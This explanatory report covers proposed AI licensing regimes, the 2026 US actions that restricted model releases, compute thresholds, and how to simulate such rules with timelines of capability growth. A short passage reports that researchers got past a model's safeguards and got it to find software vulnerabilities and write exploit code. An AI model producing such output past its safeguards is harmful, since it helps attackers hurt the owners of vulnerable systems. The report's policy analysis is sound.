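# Simulating an AI licensing regime before it is adopted

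## What an AI licensing regime is and why anyone would simulate one

An AI licensing regime is a set of rules that requires developers to get official permission before they train or release certain AI models. Other industries have had licensing for decades. In the United States, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a utility may not run a nuclear reactor without a license. Under an AI regime, legislators would define which models the rules cover, usually by the amount of computing used to train them, and put an agency in charge. A developer with a covered model would apply, submit evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards, and wait for a decision.

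A licensing regime can require permission before a model is released or before it is trained. An agency that decides before release can test the finished model, but by then the model can already be stolen or used inside the company. If the agency decides before training, it has no model to test and must rely on the developer's plans and the amount of computation planned.

Congress has not passed an AI licensing law, but in the summer of 2026 the federal government twice decided when the public could use a company's newest model. By November, the head of one leading AI company was asking for a law that would let the government stop a training run. If legislators take that up, they will have to settle details that nobody has tried out, and a policy simulation is a way to test them first.

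### Licensing and its alternatives

Governments have other ways to influence AI developers, and people often confuse them with licensing.

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish or report information such as its safety plan or any serious incident. A regulator can penalize a developer that fails to report, but cannot block the model's release. California and New York have laws of this kind. Liability applies only after someone is harmed and sues, when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. It therefore restrains developers only through the prospect of paying damages, which is a weak deterrent when the harm would exceed everything the company owns or when nobody could trace it to a particular model.

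Export controls come closest to AI licensing because they also involve official licenses. An export official decides whether a particular foreign buyer may receive a product, whereas an AI licensing authority would decide whether a model is safe enough for anyone to have. In June 2026, the US government used export controls in a way that closely resembled licensing.

For a modeler, these instruments differ in the decision the developer faces. Under a disclosure law, the developer compares the cost of a report with the cost of a fine. Under liability, it weighs precautions against possible damages. Under licensing, it has more options: apply and wait, build a smaller model that falls outside the rules, move the work to another country, or carry on without telling anyone.

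### Training compute and thresholds

Officials need a way to decide which models the rules cover before anyone knows what those models can do. They usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which the rules apply. California's 2025 disclosure law, for example, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

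That number is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware behind it. AI developers train models on specialized chips, and analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A newer chip that does twice as much work per second as an H100 counts as two. The unit leaves out some differences between chips, such as memory and connection speed, but it lets analysts add up the capacity of different kinds of chips. H100-equivalents measure how much work hardware can do per second, whereas training compute is the total work done to train a model.

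Simple arithmetic converts between the two. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, at the precision common in AI training. If it sustains 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days, or about 290 days to finish with 10,000.

Compute is an appealing trigger largely because tens of thousands of chips fill buildings, draw a great deal of power and leave purchase records, and because a developer can estimate the total before starting. Its weakness is that algorithmic efficiency improves, so reaching the same capability takes less compute each year and any fixed threshold becomes less effective. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and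 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, far below a threshold of 10^26.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reported that training compute for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling. Developers were also getting better results by using more compute when a model runs, which a count of training operations doesn't include. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to plan for replacing the metric itself as well as updating the number.

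### How the United States came to approve models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and declined to release it generally because of its hacking ability. The White House was by then considering some form of oversight, and a few officials had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The order President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) notes that Section 3(c) rules out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

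Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

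A report by Amazon researchers had alarmed the government. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that weaker models, some of them from other companies, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. This account comes from Anthropic, the company under the order, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, found it unclear whether any third party had validated the original claims. The legal basis was doubtful too. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, which notes that when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country.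 On June 23 an Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority.

Within days, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that a licensing regime now existed, and that it was the worst kind because it was arbitrary, applied after the fact, and had no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The next big release supported that reading. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned, and acknowledged that the government had asked for this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

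The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, and bases its case on the sequence of steps and the threat that the Anthropic shutdown posed to every later developer. It says the administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

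Two episodes are thin evidence of a standing regime. They show that the government could decide when a frontier model reached the public, and that a second company changed its launch within two weeks of seeing that power used on a rival. But a modeler has no rules to encode, because nobody outside could specify which models needed approval, what requirements they had to meet, or how long a decision would take.

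### The November proposals and the case against licensing

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable."

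The testing principle contains the licensing power. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei wants mandatory tests by government agencies or by organizations they license, and wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. A defined administrative process would constrain its decisions. The speed limit would impose a waiting period during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives 60 to 90 days as the possible legal minimum. A fixed wait is easy to model because it needs only a date and a definition of "much more capable," but the effect of a power to block depends on how officials would use it.

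Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, read the testing and pacing principles together as "close to a license to train." Parekh also noted that Amodei floated a limit in September on the compute that companies devote to capabilities research, but now prefers to stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

The best-known argument against licensing came earlier. In April, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-drafted the administration's AI Action Plan, objected to an FDA-style regime in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball argued that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that it is hard to imagine a single body handling them all. An agency can test a drug for its stated use, but no one can do the same for a system that writes software, answers medical questions and plans experiments. Ball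 also argued that a licensing body would hold too much power over too basic a technology, and would face pressure from the industry and its opponents. Ball would prefer national transparency rules for the gravest risks, specialized federal testing, and private organizations that verify companies' claims about their safeguards.

The June shutdown made the worry about power somewhat more credible. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in open conflict over military use of Anthropic's models, and observers could not tell whether the shutdown was a safety decision or a reprisal. The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. Rasser draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. With no trusted institution to check claims, one company's unvalidated report about a competitor's product took that product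 off the market, which Rasser considers the definition of capture. Rasser proposes a review agency with a statutory basis and safeguards against capture. Rasser seems right in the narrow sense that the lack of a licensing law did not stop the government from controlling a release. But that does not show that a statutory agency would resist political pressure, which Ball doubts.

Other critics find the November plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders is sponsoring a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, called for a ban instead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the assessments and audits would constrain companies, because a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. This doubt applies at least as much to Ball's private verifiers, who could not withhold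 a license. Amodei and Mowshowitz would both keep ordinary liability alongside any new rules.

Some of this dispute is about values, and no simulation will settle how much power a government should have. Much of the rest is about consequences, such as whether a review would delay careful developers and leave careless ones alone, and whether China would catch up in the meantime. Amodei's answer to the China question is to combine domestic rules with tight controls on chip exports, remote access to data centers and the security of model weights. Whether that combination would work depends on how its parts interact, which people can explore before they vote on it.

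### What a policy simulation is

A policy simulation is a model, a game or a role-playing exercise that shows how a rule might work out under stated assumptions. It can be a few lines of arithmetic, a computer program with hundreds of artificial companies, or a room of people playing governments and firms. The results always depend on the assumptions. For example, a simulation might estimate how many years a given threshold would cover the most capable models if algorithmic efficiency improved at a certain rate and inspectors found a certain share of violations.

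A forecast estimates what will happen and can be checked against later events, whereas a simulation explores what would happen if its assumptions held. A simulation may take forecasts as inputs, but its user can also run it on an unlikely assumption to learn whether the rule would still work.

Legal review checks whether the agency has the authority to make a rule, whether the rule's terms are definite, and whether a court would uphold it. One disputed question of this kind is whether a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. A statute can pass legal review and still fail because developers train just under the threshold.

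A regulatory sandbox is the nearest thing to a real trial. A regulator lets a few firms test products on actual customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has done since 2016. A sandbox yields evidence about real behavior that no simulation can match. But the firms are volunteers who know the regulator is watching, so a sandbox does not show how a rival government or a company intent on evading the rules would behave.

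### Why test the rules before adopting them

One reason to simulate a licensing regime before adopting it is that laws are hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with the internet, whose designers chose its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's self-replicating program infected 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed remained afterward because so much already depended on the original design. People would come to depend on a licensing regime too, as an agency hired staff, companies set up compliance departments, and data center owners chose sites or sizes to suit the rules.

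The lock-in argument applies to statutes, which Amodei, Rasser and the Center for American Progress are all asking for, rather than to executive action, which is easy to reverse. In 2026 the government imposed the June controls in an afternoon and removed them 18 days later.

The other reason to simulate a regime is that the people under a rule respond to it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, argues that risk-based AI regulation goes wrong by treating companies as passive. Developers may split or relabel a system to stay out of a regulated category, or shift work to another jurisdiction. Compliance rises on paper while the harm moves somewhere less visible. A simulation that assumes everyone obeys cannot show any of this, however carefully its thresholds are worked out.

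A very simple simulation would have exposed the main side effect of the June order. The order barred foreign persons from using the model, and because the company could not tell which users were foreign, it had to turn the model off for Americans as well. But *Transformer* suspected that officials already knew this and wanted the model offline. If so, a simulation would have changed nothing, because it helps only when the people writing a rule would want to avoid the side effects it reveals.

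One call for simulation comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who describe modeling and simulation as "essential tools" for policymakers who must act under uncertainty. Their main example is climate change. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute projected that a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 was realistic, and Exxon's researchers later modeled warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%. Meanwhile, the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. This is a persuasive argument for taking models seriously and for having someone independent run them. It is a weaker argument for simulating a licensing regime because, unlike the atmosphere, companies can change their behavior when a government passes a law. The passage is about AI's risks and likely course, and does not discuss simulating licensing rules.

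Paz comes closer to the purpose by proposing to test regulatory ideas before deployment with agent-based models, which are simulations in which many separate actors follow their own decision rules and affect one another, and with related methods. Paz would use these models to find side effects and adaptive responses that the drafters had not thought of, not to predict outcomes. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), bases the same advice on work with engineering students, where researchers used simulation to study how course rules and outside shocks drive dropout. Paz holds that universities and the AI industry share a formal structure, so methods carry over from one to the other. That claim seems too strong, because AI companies, unlike most students, have lawyers, foreign subsidiaries and governments competing to host them. A more modest lesson does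 carry over, which is that rules tend to have unexpected effects when their drafters assume people will not adapt.

Published work separately models the main parts that a simulation of AI licensing needs: the path of AI capability over the coming years, a developer's choice between complying and evading, the odds that hidden computing is detected, and the rivalry between states that fear falling behind. The reason to combine them is that each affects the others. With faster algorithmic progress, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. Fewer chips are easier to hide, so evasion becomes more tempting, and a government that suspects its rivals of evading has less reason to hold back its own developers.

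## Writing the proposed rules down and choosing a kind of model

To simulate a licensing regime, a modeler has to turn its legal text into parameters, numbers or yes-or-no settings that can change between runs of the model. Eight parameters cover most regimes: the trigger, what counts toward it, the length of the review, inspection, the penalty, exemptions, how officials update the trigger, and the goal. Statutes usually give the trigger and the maximum penalty as numbers, but the modeler has to interpret or guess the rest.

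### The trigger and what counts toward it

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's disclosure law, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Fines apply only to developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, so a program has to check the developer's revenue as well as the model's training compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures.

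Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities. A program that applied the rules to every model above 10^25 and none below it would misclassify both the models whose developers argue successfully and the smaller models the Commission designates. Giving each model a probability of coverage that is low below the threshold and close to 1 above it would work better.

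Two developers can do the same work and report different computing totals. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the questions a definition has to answer. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, and the computing that produced the text might or might not count. A run may crash and restart from an earlier checkpoint. A model may go on learning after release, so its training has no clear end date. The EU's guidelines count the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California and New York count the original run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but their definitions contain no rule on synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to write the training text. If the threshold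 is 10^26, the rules cover the model only if the text counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

A rule that counts computing operations must define how to count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The treaty counts either the equivalent operations at 16-bit precision or the operations in the format the developer used, whichever total is higher, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

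Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that training compute may be the wrong thing to count. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that uses extra compute on each answer. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is a fair objection to any simulation in which capability depends on training compute alone. A modeler can partly address it by treating the compute needed for a dangerous capability as uncertain and assuming it may fall sharply.

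### Triggers beyond the single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They expect that figure to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A rule for companies can also cover risks that aren't specific to one model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

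They consider two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rule. They reply that banking and labor law already have tests for whether companies are under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They concede that a company rule may not be enough in that case and that they have no very good answer. A simulation of a company rule should therefore include small developers, since including only the largest ones would make the rule look more effective than it is.

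The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Obernolte, combines the approaches. It starts from models above 10^26 operations and then sorts their developers by size. A "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would be assessed by a private verification organization. The government would license the verifiers rather than the models. IAPP's *A view from DC* draws the same distinction about a federal bill that relies on such verifiers, noting that the audits come after training and that no federal agency could veto a release.

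A regulator could also limit the total computing used for high-stakes training runs. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap for each period, with permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. With invented multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5, a run of 10^26 operations would use up permits for 8 × 10^25 if the developer had strong safeguards, and for 1.5 × 10^26 if it had weak ones. The modeler then needs a permit price, which cannot be taken from a statute because it depends on what developers will pay. The proposal is based on Europe's carbon market, which began with too many permits and a price crash. Christoph also admits that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold.

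### Review, inspection and penalties

None of the enacted laws makes a developer wait for approval. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new model by the day of release. New York comes closest to a license, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statute requires a filing and a fee, and does not have an official decide whether the model is safe. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

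A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval before training. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The draft sets no deadline for the decision, so a modeler has to try a range of review times. The June executive order's 30 days of early access and the 60 to 90 days under discussion for Amodei's speed limit are reasonable starting points, along with some much longer reviews in case the agency is short of staff.

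A modeler also has to convert inspection powers into a detection probability, the chance that a violation is discovered within a stated time. The draft treaty would have governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, but these rules don't translate directly into a probability. The cluster limit gives some protection even when violations go undetected, because 16 H100s sustaining 40% of their peak speed need about five years to complete 10^24 operations. An evader who used only unregistered clusters of that size, without combining them, would finish a prohibited run too late for it to be worth much. A modeler therefore has to vary the cluster limit and the training threshold together, since changing only one will give misleading results.

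Penalties differ in form as well as size. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can owe it, and a much smaller share for the largest. The EU limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. A program can store the California maximum as a constant but has to calculate the European one for each company. Both are upper limits, but a developer cares about the fine it expects to pay if officials catch it.

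### Exemptions and updates

Exemptions give developers other ways to respond to the rules. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The EU's definition leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Also in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A simulated company might therefore fund a university project, keep a model in-house for longer, or build on another developer's work, each at some cost.

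The rule for updating the trigger matters because, as algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute and stay below a fixed threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law covers its model. The legislature would have to enact any changes. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

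Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official must set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking algorithmic progress into account, but can only raise it. If better algorithms made models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. A simulation of the bill would need a threshold that can rise but not fall, and that restriction could easily matter more than the starting number.

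The table compares the enacted laws with the more distant proposals.

| Design | Trigger | Permission required? | Penalty | How the trigger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No, but the developer must notify within two weeks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission amends it |
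| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; fines only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | No, disclosure only | Up to $1 million per violation | Yearly advice to the legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | No, but a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly report may recommend changes |
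| Draft international ban | Ban above 10^24 operations; registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, from 10^22 up to the ban | Sanctions, and disruption of a project if necessary | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Tradable permits | High-stakes runs, by compute and signs of capability | Yes, in the form of permits | Escalating, with no amounts given | Regulator sets a cap for each period |
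| Company rules | For example, $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Left open | Left open | Legislators revise the spending figure |

### A goal that a program can score

None of these designs comes with a goal that a program could score directly. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its possible result: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Scoring a regime on that basis would require a second model of how AI causes disasters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law also has a more modest purpose, which is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies to use. A simulation that judged SB 53 by whether it stopped dangerous models would be testing it against a goal its drafters did not set.

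A usable goal specifies an event, a deadline, and which runs count. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, and use compute only as a proxy. A modeler can likewise express a dangerous capability as the amount of training compute needed to reach it.

The model should also record the regime's downsides, because a ban on all training would always score best if safety were the only outcome scored. Paz's list of outcomes for a policy simulation includes effects on innovation and market concentration as well as the harm that the rule is supposed to reduce. One simple measure of the downsides is the number of harmless projects that have to wait for a license.

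### Which kind of model answers which question

The simplest kind of model is a probability calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some developer attempts an unlicensed run, and inspectors find 60% of such runs before they finish. The regime then fails with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. This method needs a few estimates and the rules for combining them, and anyone can check the working. It suits questions about how long a threshold will last or how much a second method of inspection would add. It doesn't account for how developers react to enforcement. The estimate stays at 30% even if the government doubles the number of inspectors, which would presumably deter some developers.

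A game-theoretic model calculates the chance of an attempt instead of taking it as an input. The modeler lists the players, their options, what each one knows, and how much each gains or loses from every combination of choices, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone. This is the right tool for asking whether complying is in a player's interest, or whether a state would keep its side of an agreement that its rival might break. The estimates of gains and losses are the weak point, because nobody knows how much a government values a year's lead in AI. Most such models also include only two or three players and assume they calculate perfectly, and some have several equilibria with no indication of which one would happen.

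Agent-based models lack that tidy solution but allow actors to differ. Paz describes their parts: a population of actors with different characteristics and decision rules, an environment of market and technical conditions, a regulation that changes what the actors can do or what it costs, and a set of outcomes to measure. Paz wants to use these models to find pairs of rules that strengthen or undermine each other. A permit market suits them because its price emerges from trades among many different developers.

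*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates companies that learn by trial and error under a legal limit, and compares a vague version of the rule with one precise enough for a computer to apply. It measures the companies' actual conduct separately from the signal that the enforcement system receives. The precise rule raised a measure of crowding near the limit from 0.367 to 0.411 for conduct and from 0.281 to 0.403 for the signal, so the companies mostly learned to look as if they were close to the line.

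The companies and their learning rules were artificial, so He's result shows that a clear limit can produce this behavior under plausible assumptions, but not how often real companies would do it. Still, a compute threshold is about as precise as a legal limit gets, so a model of one should track the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it reports. A wider problem with agent-based models is that every decision rule adds numbers nobody has measured, and the agents can take only the actions the programmer gave them.

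In a played exercise, participants take the parts of developers, regulators and governments and choose their own moves, and a referee decides what follows. The exercise needs a scenario and players who understand the institutions they represent. It is the best way to learn that a developer might respond with, for example, a lawsuit or an appeal to a friendly senator. It cannot supply probabilities, because organizers can run only a few sessions and the outcome depends heavily on who is in the room.

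It makes sense to start with the probability calculation and add players only where someone's reaction could change the answer. Most regulators could follow such a model and dispute its numbers, which is harder with a program containing 500 simulated companies. A played exercise works best before the programming is finished, while the modeler can still add moves the participants think of.

### An invented regime

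No government has proposed the regime below. All its numbers are invented, and they are round so that a reader can check the arithmetic.

| Parameter | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer needs a license for any training run above 10^26 operations |
| What counts | The original run and all later training of the same model |
| Review time | Left open; it matters as a delay that an applicant would like to avoid |
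| Inspection | A detection probability for unlicensed runs |
| Penalty | $2 billion |
| Exemptions | None |
| Updates | None in the basic version |
| Goal | No unlicensed run reaches the dangerous capability within three years |

Training a model with the dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations today. At the H100 conversion rate used earlier, such a run would occupy about 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, compared with 29,000 for a run at the licensing threshold. A developer therefore needs a license long before its models become dangerous, and the authority starts with a tenfold margin that narrows as algorithms improve.

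The rules could also include a threshold that falls by two-thirds every year. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which 1,100 H100-equivalents could complete in 100 days. That might keep pace with better algorithms, but the authority would also have to review applications from many more developers, most of them harmless. Another optional addition is a registry where owners of large clusters must record their chips and the chips' locations. The model represents this as a higher probability of detection.

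In the goal, "unlicensed" covers a developer who illegally trains above the threshold without a license. It also covers one who stays below the threshold, where no license is needed, and still reaches the dangerous capability with a more efficient algorithm. The second developer has done nothing illegal, but the regime has still failed. If the goal counted only illegal runs, a threshold too high for anyone to cross would get a perfect score.

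## Building the capability timelines

The invented regime meets its goal only if no unlicensed training run reaches the dangerous capability within three years. To test that, a modeler needs a capability timeline, an assumed path of AI capability over the coming years. The timeline has to show when the largest developers could first build a dangerous model and when someone could first build one with a run small enough to need no license.

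### What goes into a timeline

Investment and chips determine how large the biggest training run can be. A modeler estimates its compute by multiplying the money a developer spends on its cluster by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. The research group Epoch AI used this method in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and found that investment in the largest run was growing about threefold a year. Training compute was growing 4.6-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for better chips and longer runs.

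The timeline must also include the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, g. If g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. AI also speeds up AI research, and in a simple model this raises g, because better methods let developers get more out of the same chips.

Suppose that in the worked example g is 3 and the largest run today takes 10^26 operations. The largest run grows 4.6-fold a year while the requirement falls threefold, so the gap between them closes by a factor of 13.8 a year. A tenfold gap then lasts about ten and a half months. A developer that stays below the threshold can't exceed 10^26 operations even if its budget grows, so it has to wait for efficiency alone to close the gap, which takes about 2.1 years. During the 15 months between those dates, anyone who wants the dangerous capability must either get a license or break the law.

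### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person does in two hours. The people METR times are also new to each project, and someone who knew the code would be quicker.

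In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If a modeler defined the dangerous capability as finishing a working month of 167 hours, the best public model's horizon would have to double 2.6 more times. That would take about nine and a half months at the current rate, but 17 months at the average rate since 2019, one doubling every 196 days.

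Those rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining its records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research but stressed how uncertain that share was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

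Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses evidence from the companies' own work to argue that figures like these greatly overstate what AI does in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI's agents therefore have roughly even odds of completing a task of about three hours from the company's own research, compared with METR's 27 hours for tasks with checkable answers. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the figure at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than the benchmark trend implies. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR disagrees, and its view probably deserves more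 weight on that point because it had access to Anthropic's compute data.

The right measure depends on the capability the regime is meant to control. Benchmark trends are a reasonable guide to hacking ability, because a program can check whether an attack worked, but they are a poor guide to work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

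### When a dangerous model slips under the threshold

A compute threshold depends on how much computing it takes to match the best models, which time horizons don't measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), likewise wrote on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes training done after the original run. According to a reply there, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26.

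A regime with a 10^26 trigger would therefore not have required a license for many of the year's best models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

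A short formula gives the date when a fixed threshold stops working. Let D be the compute that the dangerous capability takes today, and C the threshold. After t years the capability takes D/g^t operations. It slips under the threshold at time T, when D/g^T = C. Rearranging gives g^T = D/C, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(D/C) / ln(g).

In the example, D is 10^27 and C is 10^26, so ln(D/C) is ln(10), or about 2.3. The table shows T for three rates of efficiency gain, along with two variants of the threshold.

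| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Fixed threshold of 10^25 | 10^26, falling by two-thirds each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | Never |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | Never |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

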